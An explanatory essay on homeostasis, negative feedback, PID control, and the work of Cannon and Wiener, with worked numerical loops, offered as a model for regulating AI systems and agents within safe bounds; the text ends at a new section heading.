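# Homeostasis and negative feedback as a model for keeping AI systems within safe bounds

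## Negative feedback and the parts of a regulator

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar roughly steady while its surroundings change. Much of it depends on negative feedback, in which a system measures a deviation and acts to reduce it. Thermostats, autopilots and oil refineries use the same principle. People who deploy AI systems similarly want to keep each system inside a safe operating envelope, the set of states or behaviours they allow it, while users, data and the results of its own earlier actions disturb it. How much homeostasis can help them as a model depends on the details of how regulators work, which are easiest to see in simple machines.

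The idea came from physiology. In nineteenth-century France, Claude Bernard argued that complex animals keep their internal environment, the fluid around their cells, fairly constant whatever happens outside. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) recounts how the American physiologist Walter Cannon, some fifty years later, named this constancy "homeostasis" and made the idea more concrete. In a 1948 book, the mathematician Norbert Wiener then explained regulation in both animals and machines with one theory, cybernetics. According to *Kinorhesis*, a 2025 paper on physiological change, this theory let biologists go beyond describing stability in mammals and look for control mechanisms common to all living things.

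### A thermostat, part by part

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, starts with a household furnace. The regulated variable is the room's temperature, which a sensor in the thermostat measures. The set-point is the temperature the householder has chosen, and the error is the set-point minus the measured value. A controller turns the error into a command to open or close the gas valve. The furnace makes the correction. Engineers call this part an actuator, and physiologists call it an effector. The disturbance is heat leaking out through the walls, and wind or an open door makes it worse.

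In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside, and at six in the morning the set-point rises from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace turns on, warms the room to slightly above 65°F, then shuts off. When the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace turns on again, and the cycle repeats for as long as the weather stays cold.

A regulator can hold steady only what its sensor measures, which may differ from what its owner cares about. If the thermostat is in a living room with a roaring fire, someone working in the study will be cold even though the thermostat reads the set temperature. The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot. He found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap, and they got out just before the batch exploded.

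A set-point, the value a regulator keeps a variable near, is also different from the range the body can survive. A person can survive only with a core temperature between 27 and 44°C, according to *Historical Introduction*, a chapter on the origins of control theory, but the body keeps typical fluctuations to about a tenth of the largest deviation it can survive. In physiology, "set-point" is a loose term. Modell and colleagues use it for whatever mechanism establishes the normal range, and note that it need not be a single or fixed value and that it changes, as in fever.

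A safe operating envelope is a range of acceptable states. A regulator with a set-point makes corrections all the time, even when the system is well inside that range. A mechanism that enforces only the range can leave the system alone until it nears the edge, but then has less room and time to act.

### One loop in numbers

Suppose a variable x should stay at 0, and something outside the loop pushes it up by 1 at every step. The regulator measures x and subtracts k times its current value. The number k is the gain, the size of the correction for a given error:

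x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − k·x(t)

With k = 0.5 and a start at 0, x goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2 instead of returning to 0. It stops changing only when the correction cancels the push of 1 per step, and the correction, which is half of x, equals 1 only when x is 2. At x = 0 there would be no correction, so the push would move x away again. Engineers call this remaining deviation the steady-state error, and in this loop it is 1/k.

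A higher gain shrinks the error, but if the gain is too high the variable never settles. At k = 1 the variable settles at 1. At k = 2 it jumps between 0 and 1 forever, and at higher gains the swings grow, so no gain that lets the variable settle can reduce the error to one half. Åström and Murray (2020) find the same trade-off in *Feedback Systems*, using a simulated process with a target of 1. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, but the response swings more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

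Correction in proportion to the present error therefore cannot remove the error by itself. The regulator can also correct for past error by keeping a running sum of every value x has taken and, at each step, subtracting a tenth of that sum as well as half of x. Now x rises to 1, 1.4 and 1.46, then falls to 0.31 by the tenth step and 0.05 by the fifteenth. When x has settled at 0, the running sum is 10. A tenth of that is 1, which exactly cancels the push, so the loop no longer needs a present error to produce the correction.

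This is integral correction. Once the loop has settled, the running sum of the error has stopped changing, which can happen only if the error is zero. Åström and Murray point out that the proof does not require the process to be linear. The loop does have to settle, though, and too much integral gain can prevent that.

Integral correction can also fail when the actuator, the part that carries out the correction, reaches its limit. In one of the same book's simulations, a car with cruise control meets a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the throttle fully open. The error persists, so the sum keeps growing, even though the throttle can't open any further. By the time the car is back at the right speed, 20 seconds after meeting the hill, the sum is so large that the throttle stays wide open and the car overshoots. It takes another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this windup,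 and they prevent it by limiting the sum while the actuator is at its limit.

A regulator can also respond to how fast the error is changing. For example, the first loop, with k = 0.5 and no running sum, could also subtract 0.3 times the latest change in x at each step. The second value would then be 1.2 instead of 1.5, because x has just risen by 1. The end point would still be 2, because the extra correction is zero once x stops changing.

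| Step | Present error only | With accumulated error | With rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.97 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

The regulator can use the error's rate of change to forecast the error a short time ahead, by extending its current slope in a straight line. It can then push harder while the error is growing and ease off while it is shrinking. This damps swings that the other corrections would cause, but it also amplifies noise, because a jittery sensor shows rapid changes where there are none. The combination of all three corrections is called PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative, but many regulators leave out the derivative term. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4% of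 the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% used all three.

### Unknown disturbances and forecast ones

The correction in these loops depended only on x, with no measurement of the push. If the push had been 3 instead of 1, the version with the running sum would still have brought x back to 0 without retuning. Wiener writes in *Cybernetics* that stable feedback makes performance "less dependent on the load". The main attraction of feedback is that a designer need not list in advance everything that might go wrong, so long as the problem shows up in the measured variable and the correction is strong enough to counter it.

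Cruise control shows how much feedback can help. In the worked example in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a car whose controller sets the throttle for 65 mph without using the speedometer loses 5 mph on a 1% slope. With feedback and a controller gain of 10, it loses only about 0.05 mph. However, the car with feedback runs at about 64.4 mph on the flat, which is another example of steady-state error. The control engineers Åström and Murray (2006) simulate cars of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kg using the same controller with an integral term, and all three reach the desired speed within about five seconds.

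But this kind of feedback acts only after an error occurs. That is a minor problem for a room that is two degrees too cold for a while, but a serious one when a system deletes a file or sends out a secret, because the first error does harm that no later correction can undo.

Feedforward acts earlier, on a measurement or forecast of the disturbance itself. Electricity demand follows a known daily cycle, so a power station's boiler controller can raise steam before demand rises. Similarly, breathing quickens in anticipation of exercise, before oxygen has fallen. Feedforward depends on an accurate forecast. In the numerical loop, a regulator that predicted the push perfectly would subtract 1 at each step, and x would stay at 0. If it predicted 0.8 and had no feedback, x would grow by 0.2 at every step without limit. Adding feedback with a gain of 0.5 makes x settle at 0.4, compared with 2 under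 feedback alone. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), robots commonly combine the two methods, using a model to predict the forces a movement needs and feedback to correct the model's errors.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build a reply. During each run, the network's layers compute long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The weights usually stay the same between conversations, but the activations depend on the text. Researchers with access to the network can read and alter the activations as it runs.

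The weights come from training. The model first learns to predict a large amount of existing text. Later, developers often have it produce answers, score each answer with a number called the training reward, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Once the model is in use, there is ordinarily no reward signal to correct a bad answer, so its good behavior depends on what it learned in training unless someone builds a separate regulator around it.

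An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. A program gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes (to run code or search the web, for example), adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. A long-running agent repeats this cycle for hours or days with little supervision. The cycle is feedback in Åström and Murray's broad sense, in which two systems each influence the other. Negative feedback also requires a measured variable, a reference value and a correction that shrinks the difference between them. An agent may have none of these. If it writes a mistaken conclusion into its notes and later builds on it as fact, the error grows with each cycle, which is positive feedback.

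### Five questions for any regulator

A gland and a filter on a language model's output have little in common physically, but the same five questions apply to both:

1. What does the regulator measure?
2. Who, or what, sets the reference?
3. What makes the correction?
4. How fast does it act?
5. What happens when the regulated variable passes the limit?

A thermostat measures the air temperature at one spot on one wall. The householder sets the reference temperature, the furnace makes the correction, and the room responds over minutes. The furnace's maximum output limits the correction. If a house at 65°F loses heat faster on a cold night than the furnace can produce it, the furnace runs continuously and the house still cools, until its heat loss falls to match the furnace's output.

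## Cannon's homeostasis: how a body holds its blood steady

In 1878, Claude Bernard called a fixed internal environment "the condition of free and independent life", which became the best-known wording of his idea. Bechtel and Bich (2024) set out the surrounding argument in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*. Bernard divided living things into three groups by how far they depend on their surroundings. Seeds lead a latent life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates lead an "oscillating" life, because their activity rises and falls with outside conditions. Only birds and mammals lead a free life, staying about as active in any weather.

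Birds and mammals owe this freedom to the fluid around their cells. Even in winter, a muscle cell in a dog's leg sits in fluid that the blood keeps warm and supplied with food and oxygen. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that Bernard thought the steady fluid made the free life possible, not the other way round.

Bernard thought such an animal must respond constantly to its surroundings to keep its internal fluid steady. He named four things it must maintain (water, heat, oxygen and reserves of energy) and described several mechanisms working together on each. He used loose terms for the result, writing that water showed "relative constancy" and that oxygen stayed "more or less constant".

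### Cannon's propositions

Walter Cannon published six propositions about steady states in 1925 and introduced the word "homeostasis" in 1926. He formed it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he wanted it to allow for some variation. He developed the idea in a 1929 paper, "Organization for Physiological Homeostasis", and in his 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body* he described how the body regulates water, sugar, proteins, oxygen and temperature.

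The 1929 paper distinguishes regulating supplies from regulating processes. The body takes in supplies such as glucose and water only when an animal eats or drinks, but uses them all the time, so it needs stores. The body regulates continuous processes, such as breathing and heat production, by speeding them up or slowing them down.

Cannon described two ways the body stores a supply. In "storage by inundation", a surplus in the blood floods into the loose connective tissue under the skin and around the muscles, then returns when the level in the blood drops. In "storage by segregation", the body converts the surplus into another form and stores it separately. The liver and muscles, for example, turn glucose into glycogen, a starch-like substance. If the level in the blood still rises too high, the kidneys excrete the surplus.

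His six propositions, in paraphrase, were these:

1. A body is open to its surroundings and faces endless disturbances, so if some state in it stays steady, something must be acting, or ready to act, to keep it steady.
2. A state stays steady because any drift automatically strengthens whatever resists the drift.
3. An agent that pushes a state in one direction does not also push it in the opposite direction at the same point.
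4. Two agents that oppose each other in one part of the body may cooperate in another.
5. Several agents may maintain a single state, acting together or one after another.
6. Anyone who finds an agent that shifts a state in one direction should look for something that controls that agent or opposes it.

The second proposition describes negative feedback without using the term, more than twenty years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The words "ready to act" in the first proposition matter because, as Cannon explained, the body in some cases lets a state drift within limits, perhaps with only simple chemical adjustments, and brings in more complex responses when the state passes those limits. This is closer to keeping the state within a range than to holding it at a set-point.

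Cannon gives ranges for temperature too. Human body temperature normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day. A fall to 24°C may not kill, though it is far too cold for activity. A lasting temperature of 42 to 43°C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells begin to coagulate.

Cannon thought the idea might be useful outside physiology. In a passage that Citizendium quotes, he wrote that the methods animals use to stay stable might be "suggestive for other kinds of organization".

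### Blood sugar after a meal and during a fast

Cannon's only figure illustrating homeostasis shows glucose, the sugar that cells use as fuel. He measured its concentration in the blood in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), where a decilitre is a tenth of a litre.

| Blood glucose (mg/dl) | What happens, in Cannon's account |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Glucose overflows through the kidneys |
| 130 to 180 | Surplus glucose moves into connective tissue and glycogen stores |
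| 70 to 130 | Common variation |
| 45 to 70 | "Margin of safety": glycogen turns back into glucose |
| About 45 and below | Serious symptoms |

Modern ranges for healthy people are narrower. *Regulation of Skeletal Muscle Glucose Transport and Glucose Metabolism by Exercise Training* gives blood glucose levels of less than 100 mg/dl after fasting and less than 140 mg/dl two hours after a test dose of glucose.

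After a meal, glucose passes from the gut into the blood. Beta cells in the pancreas, a gland behind the stomach, respond to the rise in blood glucose by releasing the hormone insulin. Insulin stops the liver from releasing glucose and makes muscle and fat tissue take in more of it. It also switches on the enzyme that builds glycogen, as *Protein Targeting to Glycogen (PTG)* describes, so the liver stores glucose instead of releasing it. Blood glucose then falls, and the pancreas releases less insulin.

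This takes a few hours at most. In the 2023 experiment *Short-term fasting lowers glucagon levels under euglycemic and hypoglycemic conditions*, healthy volunteers ate a breakfast of about 760 kilocalories. Their blood glucose peaked 60 minutes later and rose again after lunch. When volunteers skipped both meals, their blood glucose did not change, but their liver glycogen fell. After the lunch period, liver glycogen was 73% higher with meals than without. Someone who measured only blood glucose in the fasting volunteers would have missed the shrinking glycogen store that kept it steady.

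During a fast, the body's own use of glucose is a large disturbance. *Role of prior feeding status in mediating the effects of exercise* reports that glucose flows through the blood of a fasting person at about 2.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per minute, or 154 milligrams a minute for someone weighing 70 kg. Five litres of blood at 90 mg/dl hold 4.5 grams of glucose, so the liver must supply that much glucose about every half hour.

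The liver produces this glucose by breaking down glycogen and by making new glucose from other materials, such as amino acids. Glucagon, a hormone from the alpha cells of the pancreas, promotes both processes. For roughly the first 24 hours, each provides about half of the glucose. After 46 to 64 hours, the flow has dropped to about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram per minute, mainly because glycogen is running out. The production of new glucose stays fairly constant, which implies that the contribution from glycogen has fallen from about 1.1 to about 0.5.

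Insulin and glucagon fit Cannon's third and sixth propositions well, since each pushes blood sugar in one direction and opposes the other. But according to *Glycemia Regulation*, a 2020 paper on the feedback account of blood sugar, both hormones are always in the blood, and only their amounts change. The liver responds to the balance between them. In the experiment with skipped meals, fasting lowered glucagon, which suggests that low insulin matters more than high glucagon in a short fast.

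*Stratodynamics* (2026) notes that insulin release can begin at the sight or smell of food, before any glucose from the meal has entered the blood. This early response is an example of feedforward, and it gives the slower parts of the system a head start.

### Cats without sympathetic nerves

Cannon also studied what happens when an animal loses part of its regulatory system. The sympathetic nerves run from the spinal cord to the heart, blood vessels, liver, skin and adrenal glands through two chains of ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) beside the spine. In an emergency, they speed up the heart, redirect blood and trigger the release of adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose. Cannon and four collaborators removed both chains from cats, cutting off this whole route from the brain to the organs, and reported the results in 1929.

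The cats survived, and according to Whonamedit, a dictionary of medical eponyms, they could live normally in "uniformly serene circumstances" but showed deficiencies under physiological stress. In the cold they could not raise their fur or narrow the blood vessels in their skin, so they lost more heat than an intact cat and had to rely more on shivering. They were less capable of hard exertion. When something frightened them, their blood sugar no longer rose to fuel a fight or an escape.

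In a warm laboratory with regular meals, the cats would have had little need of the missing nerves. An observer could not have told from a resting cat's temperature whether it had lost them. In his first proposition, Cannon infers a regulator from a steady state, but the inference works only if something is disturbing that state. To find out whether a regulator works, an experimenter has to disturb the system and observe the response. The cats' shivering also illustrates the fifth proposition, because it depends on other nerves and still worked after the operation.

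### Does the body have set-points?

Most textbooks now explain homeostasis with a thermostat. Bechtel and Bich argue that this picture came from Wiener and the other cyberneticists, and that it narrowed what Bernard and Cannon meant. Cannon had described ranges, stores, overflows and many cooperating agents, whereas the thermostat picture has only negative feedback and one target value for each variable. By 1982, students could read in a leading physiology textbook that essentially all of the body's control mechanisms work by negative feedback.

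The physiologist Harold Hammel put the picture into an equation for body temperature in 1965:

R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

Here R is the body's metabolic rate, R₀ is its resting value, T_h is the measured temperature, T_set is the set-point and α is the gain. For heat production α has to be negative, so that a colder body produces more heat. The correction is proportional to the present error, so in constant cold the body would settle slightly below T_set, with a steady-state error like the one in the first numerical loop.

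No mechanism in Cannon's figure for blood sugar compares a measurement with a target. Inundation does not even need a sensor, because glucose flows into the tissue when there is more of it in the blood and flows back when there is less. These flows do oppose the deviation, as a cyberneticist could point out, but they do so without a stored target. Changing a level that comes from a balance of flows therefore requires changing the flows, whereas a householder can change a room's temperature by turning a thermostat dial.

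Physiologists have looked for a physical set-point in the body without much success. Hammel thought that the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, acted as the thermostat. Andrej Romanovsky later argued that it does not compare the current temperature with a set-point. He prefers the term "balance point" for the temperature that results when many independent loops act at once. Others keep the term "set-point" as a metaphor, meaning that the body behaves as if it had one. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* similarly describes the body's supposed comparators, such as a "glucostat" for blood sugar, as "metaphorical constructs".

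Fitzgerald and Bean (2018), in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, looked for evidence of a glucose set-point in population data. If each person has their own set-point and reaches it by adjusting insulin, people with lower set-points should need more insulin, so low glucose should go with high insulin across a population. They collected five correlations between glucose and insulin from published studies, and all five were positive, the opposite of this prediction. In the largest study, of about 7,000 people, the correlations were 0.39 for males and 0.42 for females. Five correlations between calcium and the hormone that controls it also contradicted the set-point model.

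This is good evidence against a regulator that brings each person exactly to a personal target, but weaker evidence against set-points in general, because a proportional regulator with a set-point can produce the same pattern. For example, two people might both have a set-point of 80, a glucose level of 200 without insulin, and a release of one unit of insulin for each point above 80. If each unit lowers glucose by 3 points in one person and 5 in the other, the first settles at 110 with 30 units and the second at 100 with 20. The person with more glucose also has more insulin, although both have the same set-point.

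### Fever, anticipation and changing targets

Other critics accept set-points but dispute that they stay fixed. Fever is the standard example. A person with an infection who shivers under extra blankets at 38°C is still regulating their temperature. Shivering and blankets both raise body temperature, so the body is working towards a higher level than usual, probably one less favourable to the infection. Someone who has overheated in the sun may have the same temperature, but sweats and looks for shade. The two cases therefore differ in the direction of the correction, which a temperature reading alone does not show.

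Nicholas Mrosovsky showed in 1971 that a hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but at a lower level. Bernard had thought that the animal's surroundings determined its temperature. Mrosovsky later described how the animal warms itself from time to time, which lets it get rid of waste such as urea. In 1990 he named changes in the regulated level "rheostasis", after the rheostat, an electrical device with an adjustable setting.

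Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer went further in 1988 with "allostasis", which they defined as "stability through change". In their view, a healthy body predicts its needs and adjusts many variables together to meet them. For example, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the stress hormone cortisol rises before waking. Sterling later argued that allostasis should replace homeostasis, because homeostasis wrongly assumes constant set-points and explains regulation as a reaction to errors that have already happened.

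Defenders of homeostasis reply that it never assumed either thing. Billman points to Cannon's use of the word "similar", and to a line in *The Wisdom of the Body* that describes homeostasis as "a condition which may vary, but is relatively constant". Billman also counts feedforward as part of homeostasis, and says that higher brain centres can shift the range that a feedback loop maintains. For example, at rest a reflex slows the heart when blood pressure rises, yet during exercise heart rate and blood pressure rise together. Raven and colleagues found in 2006 that the reflex keeps working during exercise, but around a higher pressure.

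The physiologist David Goldstein also defines homeostasis broadly. Life Lines' *historical perspectives on homeostasis* (2019), a summary based on one of his essays, counts feedforward, such as releasing digestive enzymes at the sight of food, and buffering as homeostasis. Buffering reduces a disturbance before any correction is necessary, as fur and penguins' huddling do against cold.

This reply is convincing on ranges, because Cannon's own figures are ranges, but less convincing on anticipation and changing targets. Bechtel and Bich concede that neither Bernard nor Cannon discussed bodies that maintain different conditions at different times. Cannon knew that temperature varies over the day but did not treat this as something the body does for a purpose. Bechtel and Bich argue that the older framework can accommodate these discoveries because it defines regulation by its goal, which is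 to keep the animal able to do what it must to live. This goal also provides a way to judge a change of target. Raising body temperature by 1 or 2°C to fight an infection serves the goal, but raising it by 4 or 5°C does not.

Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, which is sympathetic to Sterling, reports little disagreement that the brain produces anticipatory behaviour. The remaining factual question is whether anything in the body stores a target value. Fever does not settle this, because an infection might change a stored target, or it might change the temperature at which each separate loop starts to act.

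Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, question how much animals regulate their internal conditions. They estimate that nearly 80% of publications on homeostasis draw at least partly on mammals, which generally regulate tightly. In freshwater turtles, by contrast, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood may swing by more than 100 mmHg during unusually long dives of nearly three hours. Burggren and Wang suggest that such loose or intermittent regulation may use less energy than constant tight control, and that many animals hold some variables steady while leaving others unregulated.

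### The five questions for blood sugar

The regulated variable is the concentration of glucose in the blood. Cells in the pancreas and the hypothalamus sense it, and the same organs act as controllers. Evolution, rather than a person, set the reference level by shaping how strongly the pancreas, liver and muscles respond to glucose and to each other's signals. Those responses produce the normal level whether or not any part of the body also stores a target.

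Insulin and glucagon act as signals, but the liver, muscles and fat tissue correct blood glucose by storing it or, in the liver's case, releasing it. After a meal, glucose peaks in about an hour and is usually back near its fasting level within a few hours. During a fast, the liver can keep replacing lost glucose for days, though it has to make a growing share of it from scratch as glycogen runs out.

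When blood glucose rises above about 180 mg/dl, the excess spills into the urine, which wastes fuel but brings the level down. When glucose falls below its normal range, the body must release more of it within a margin of about 25 mg/dl, because serious symptoms begin at around 45 mg/dl.

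## Wiener's negative feedback: gun directors, tremor and late correction

Norbert Wiener's work on anti-aircraft gunnery in the Second World War led him to use negative feedback to explain both how guns are aimed and how the body regulates blood sugar, even though a gunner had seconds to deal with a passing plane and the body can take a few hours to bring blood sugar back to its usual level after a meal. His theory also explains how a late correction can make an error worse.

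### The anti-aircraft predictor

By the start of the war, planes flew so fast that a gunner who fired straight at one would miss, because it would have moved on before the shell arrived. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener recounts how he and Julian Bigelow worked on a device to forecast where the plane would be. The simplest forecast extends the plane's course in a straight line. Pilots under fire zigzag, but too sharp a turn could knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane, and a pilot under stress tends to fall back on trained habits. Wiener and Bigelow hoped that these limits made curved paths predictable too, and tried out their methods on an early computer.

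According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. The system he was trying to model included the person flying the plane and, usually, another pointing the gun. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback is extremely important in voluntary movement. Someone picking up a pencil decides to pick it up without deciding which muscles to contract, and the movement then proceeds so that the remaining gap shrinks at each stage.

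If people control their movements by feedback, that feedback could fail as it does in machines. A ship's steering engine that corrects too sharply makes the rudder overshoot, then overshoot further the other way, until it swings wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who had worked with Cannon at Harvard, whether any illness made people overshoot like this when they reached for something. Rosenblueth answered at once that purpose tremor did, and that it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.

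### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a short paper about purpose in animals and machines, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They look at an object only from outside, define its behaviour as any change with respect to its surroundings, and classify behaviour by a series of divisions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive, such as a bird's soaring flight |
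| Can an observer interpret the action as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Random, such as a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal guide the action while it is under way? | Feedback, such as a target-seeking torpedo | Non-feedback, such as a snake's strike |
| Does the action anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, such as a cat running to where a mouse is heading | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

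Each row after the first divides the "yes" group of the row above. A goal, in their sense, is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock is therefore not purposeful, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its orderly movement has no final condition to reach.

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet their own table includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes could not reach its muscles in time to change the movement. The two statements are consistent only if the requirement is weak. The paper says that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the snake does need to see the frog before it strikes. Similarly, nobody can steer an anti-aircraft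 shell after it leaves the gun, so the gunner needed a forecast of where the aircraft would be.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error. Scientists had long distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. Feedback avoids this problem. A target-seeking torpedo turns because of where the target is now relative to its course, not because of a collision that hasn't happened yet. The chapter "The Engineering of Purpose" in *The Things We Do* describes this as circular causation, in which present causes have present effects.

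### Is this too cheap a notion of purpose?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that these definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that even a perfectly still object shows "behaviour" by their definition if the things around it move. The definition of purpose is almost as broad. A wind-up toy that runs across the floor until a wall stops it supplies its own energy and ends in a definite position relative to another object, so an observer could say that its purpose was to reach the wall. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In his own account, purpose involves beliefs and desires.

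Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, appeared in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, followed by a rejoinder from Taylor. Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor seems to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they ask the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person drives the car or mechanical sensors and controls guide it, evidently thinking it would make none.

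The car is a good answer to the objection that purpose is too easy to attribute, at least for behaviour with feedback. Whoever or whatever is steering, the car turns after the man if he dodges, whereas the toy runs on exactly as before if someone moves the wall. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by disturbing them, just as Cannon had to disturb his cats to find out what they had lost, without asking whether either has beliefs. This test doesn't distinguish the snake from the toy, because the snake also cannot respond once it has started to strike.

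It is also less convincing on how to identify the goal. A car following a man may be going to hit him or to stop a metre behind him, and until it gets close, its behaviour fits both goals. A feedback analysis can show which variable a system is correcting, and towards what value, but only for the conditions in which someone has observed it. Knowing the designer's intention isn't enough to identify the goal either, because the machine may correct towards something else.

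### Two patients

Wiener opens "Feedback and Oscillation", a chapter of *Cybernetics*, with two patients whose muscles are healthy. The first walks uncertainly, watching his legs and kicking each one forward, and falls if blindfolded. Late syphilis has damaged the part of his spinal cord that receives sensations from his joints, muscles and soles. The second seems well while he sits still, but if someone offers him a cigarette, he swings his hand past it, then past it again on the way back, and keeps swinging. The same swinging empties a glass of water before he can get it to his mouth. He has an injured cerebellum and purpose tremor.

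The five questions from the opening section show where each patient's regulator has failed. When someone reaches for a glass, the regulated variable is the distance between hand and glass. Nerves in the joints and muscles measure the hand's position, with help from the eyes. The person sets the goal, and the muscles make the correction, much faster than a gland could. The first patient has lost most of the feedback from his joints and muscles, so he relies on his eyes. The second can still sense where his hand is, but his correction is out of proportion to the error, and the water spills when the swings of his hand exceed the limit.

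Wiener called the tremor "a most significant confirmation" of the view that voluntary movement works by feedback. It deserves some weight, because he and Bigelow inferred from machines that such an illness might exist, then had to ask whether it did. Still, the evidence is a resemblance between the patient's swings and a machine's. Too high a gain, too long a delay or too little damping can each produce growing swings in a feedback loop, and the resemblance can't show which of them the injury causes. Wiener thought the cerebellum probably sets the strength of a muscle's response in proportion to what the body senses, which would make the fault one of gain.

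Wiener does not attribute all tremors to the same feedback loop. He attributes the tremor of Parkinson's disease to a different set of feedbacks, which maintain posture and muscle tone. This tremor typically appears at rest and often eases when the patient does something, so some surgeons with the disease operate quite efficiently.

### A late correction in numbers

The loop from the opening section shows how delay causes such swings. Something pushes x up by 1 at every step, and the regulator subtracts k times the current value of x. With k = 1.2, x jumps to 1, drops to 0.8 and soon settles at 0.83, the steady-state error of 1/k. Now suppose that the regulator receives each measurement one step late, so that it corrects for the previous value of x:

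x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − k·x(t−1)

The push and the gain are the same as before, and x again starts at 0, but now it never settles.

| Step | k = 1.2, no delay | k = 1.2, one step late | k = 0.5, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.76 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| 11 | 0.83 | −1.94 | 2.03 |
| 14 | 0.83 | 4.38 | 2.00 |
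| 17 | 0.83 | −3.58 | 2.00 |

The trouble is clearest between steps 4 and 5. At step 4, x has already fallen to 0.4, so an up-to-date regulator would subtract only 0.48 and let the push raise x again. The late regulator is still responding to the 1.8 of step 3, so it subtracts 2.16 and drives x down to −0.76, further from the level where it would settle. Rosenblueth and colleagues had described the same effect, writing that poorly damped feedback "becomes therefore positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation".

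A one-step delay halves the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, from 2 to 1. Let e be the distance of x from its settling point. Without delay, e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t), which shrinks if k is between 0 and 2. With a one-step delay, e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1). If e is multiplied by a fixed number z at each step, then z² − z + k = 0. For any k above 1/4, this equation has two complex solutions, so x swings around its settling point. The product of the solutions is k, so each has size √k, and the swings grow or shrink by that factor per step. They shrink only if k is below 1. At k = 1.2, they grow by nearly 10% per step.

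Longer delays lower the limit further, to about 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten. A regulator can cope with delay by correcting more gently, as the last column of the table shows, but this leaves a larger steady-state error. With a delay of ten steps, the closest x can settle to 0 is about 6.7, whereas without delay it can settle almost as close as 0.5.

Wiener works out such limits for several kinds of machine. If the part that makes the correction responds gradually, with one simple lag or two in a row, the loop stays stable however strong the feedback is. With three lags, the loop can become unstable if the feedback is too strong. If the part instead repeats its input after a fixed delay, the strength of the feedback can't exceed 1, however short the delay.

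He also describes three ways around the problem. One is to add a second feedback loop inside the first. If an automatic pilot turns a ship's rudder at a speed proportional to the error in the ship's course, no amount of feedback will make the ship settle. A second loop that keeps the rudder's angle proportional to the course error solves this, and ships did use one. Another way is to correct the predicted error instead of the current one, as a duck hunter does by aiming ahead of the duck. A third is to test the system with small disturbances, as a driver on an icy road does by making quick, slight movements of the steering wheel to feel how slippery the surface is before the car skids. This works only if the response to small, fast movements is a good guide to the response to larger, slower ones.

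The regulators that Cannon studied can be slow because very few changes inside the body do serious or permanent damage in a fraction of a second. Wiener notes that the nerves serving them carry signals slowly, and that many of their messages travel as hormones in the blood. A regulator can tolerate more delay when the thing it regulates takes longer to go wrong.

### Machines faster than the people in charge

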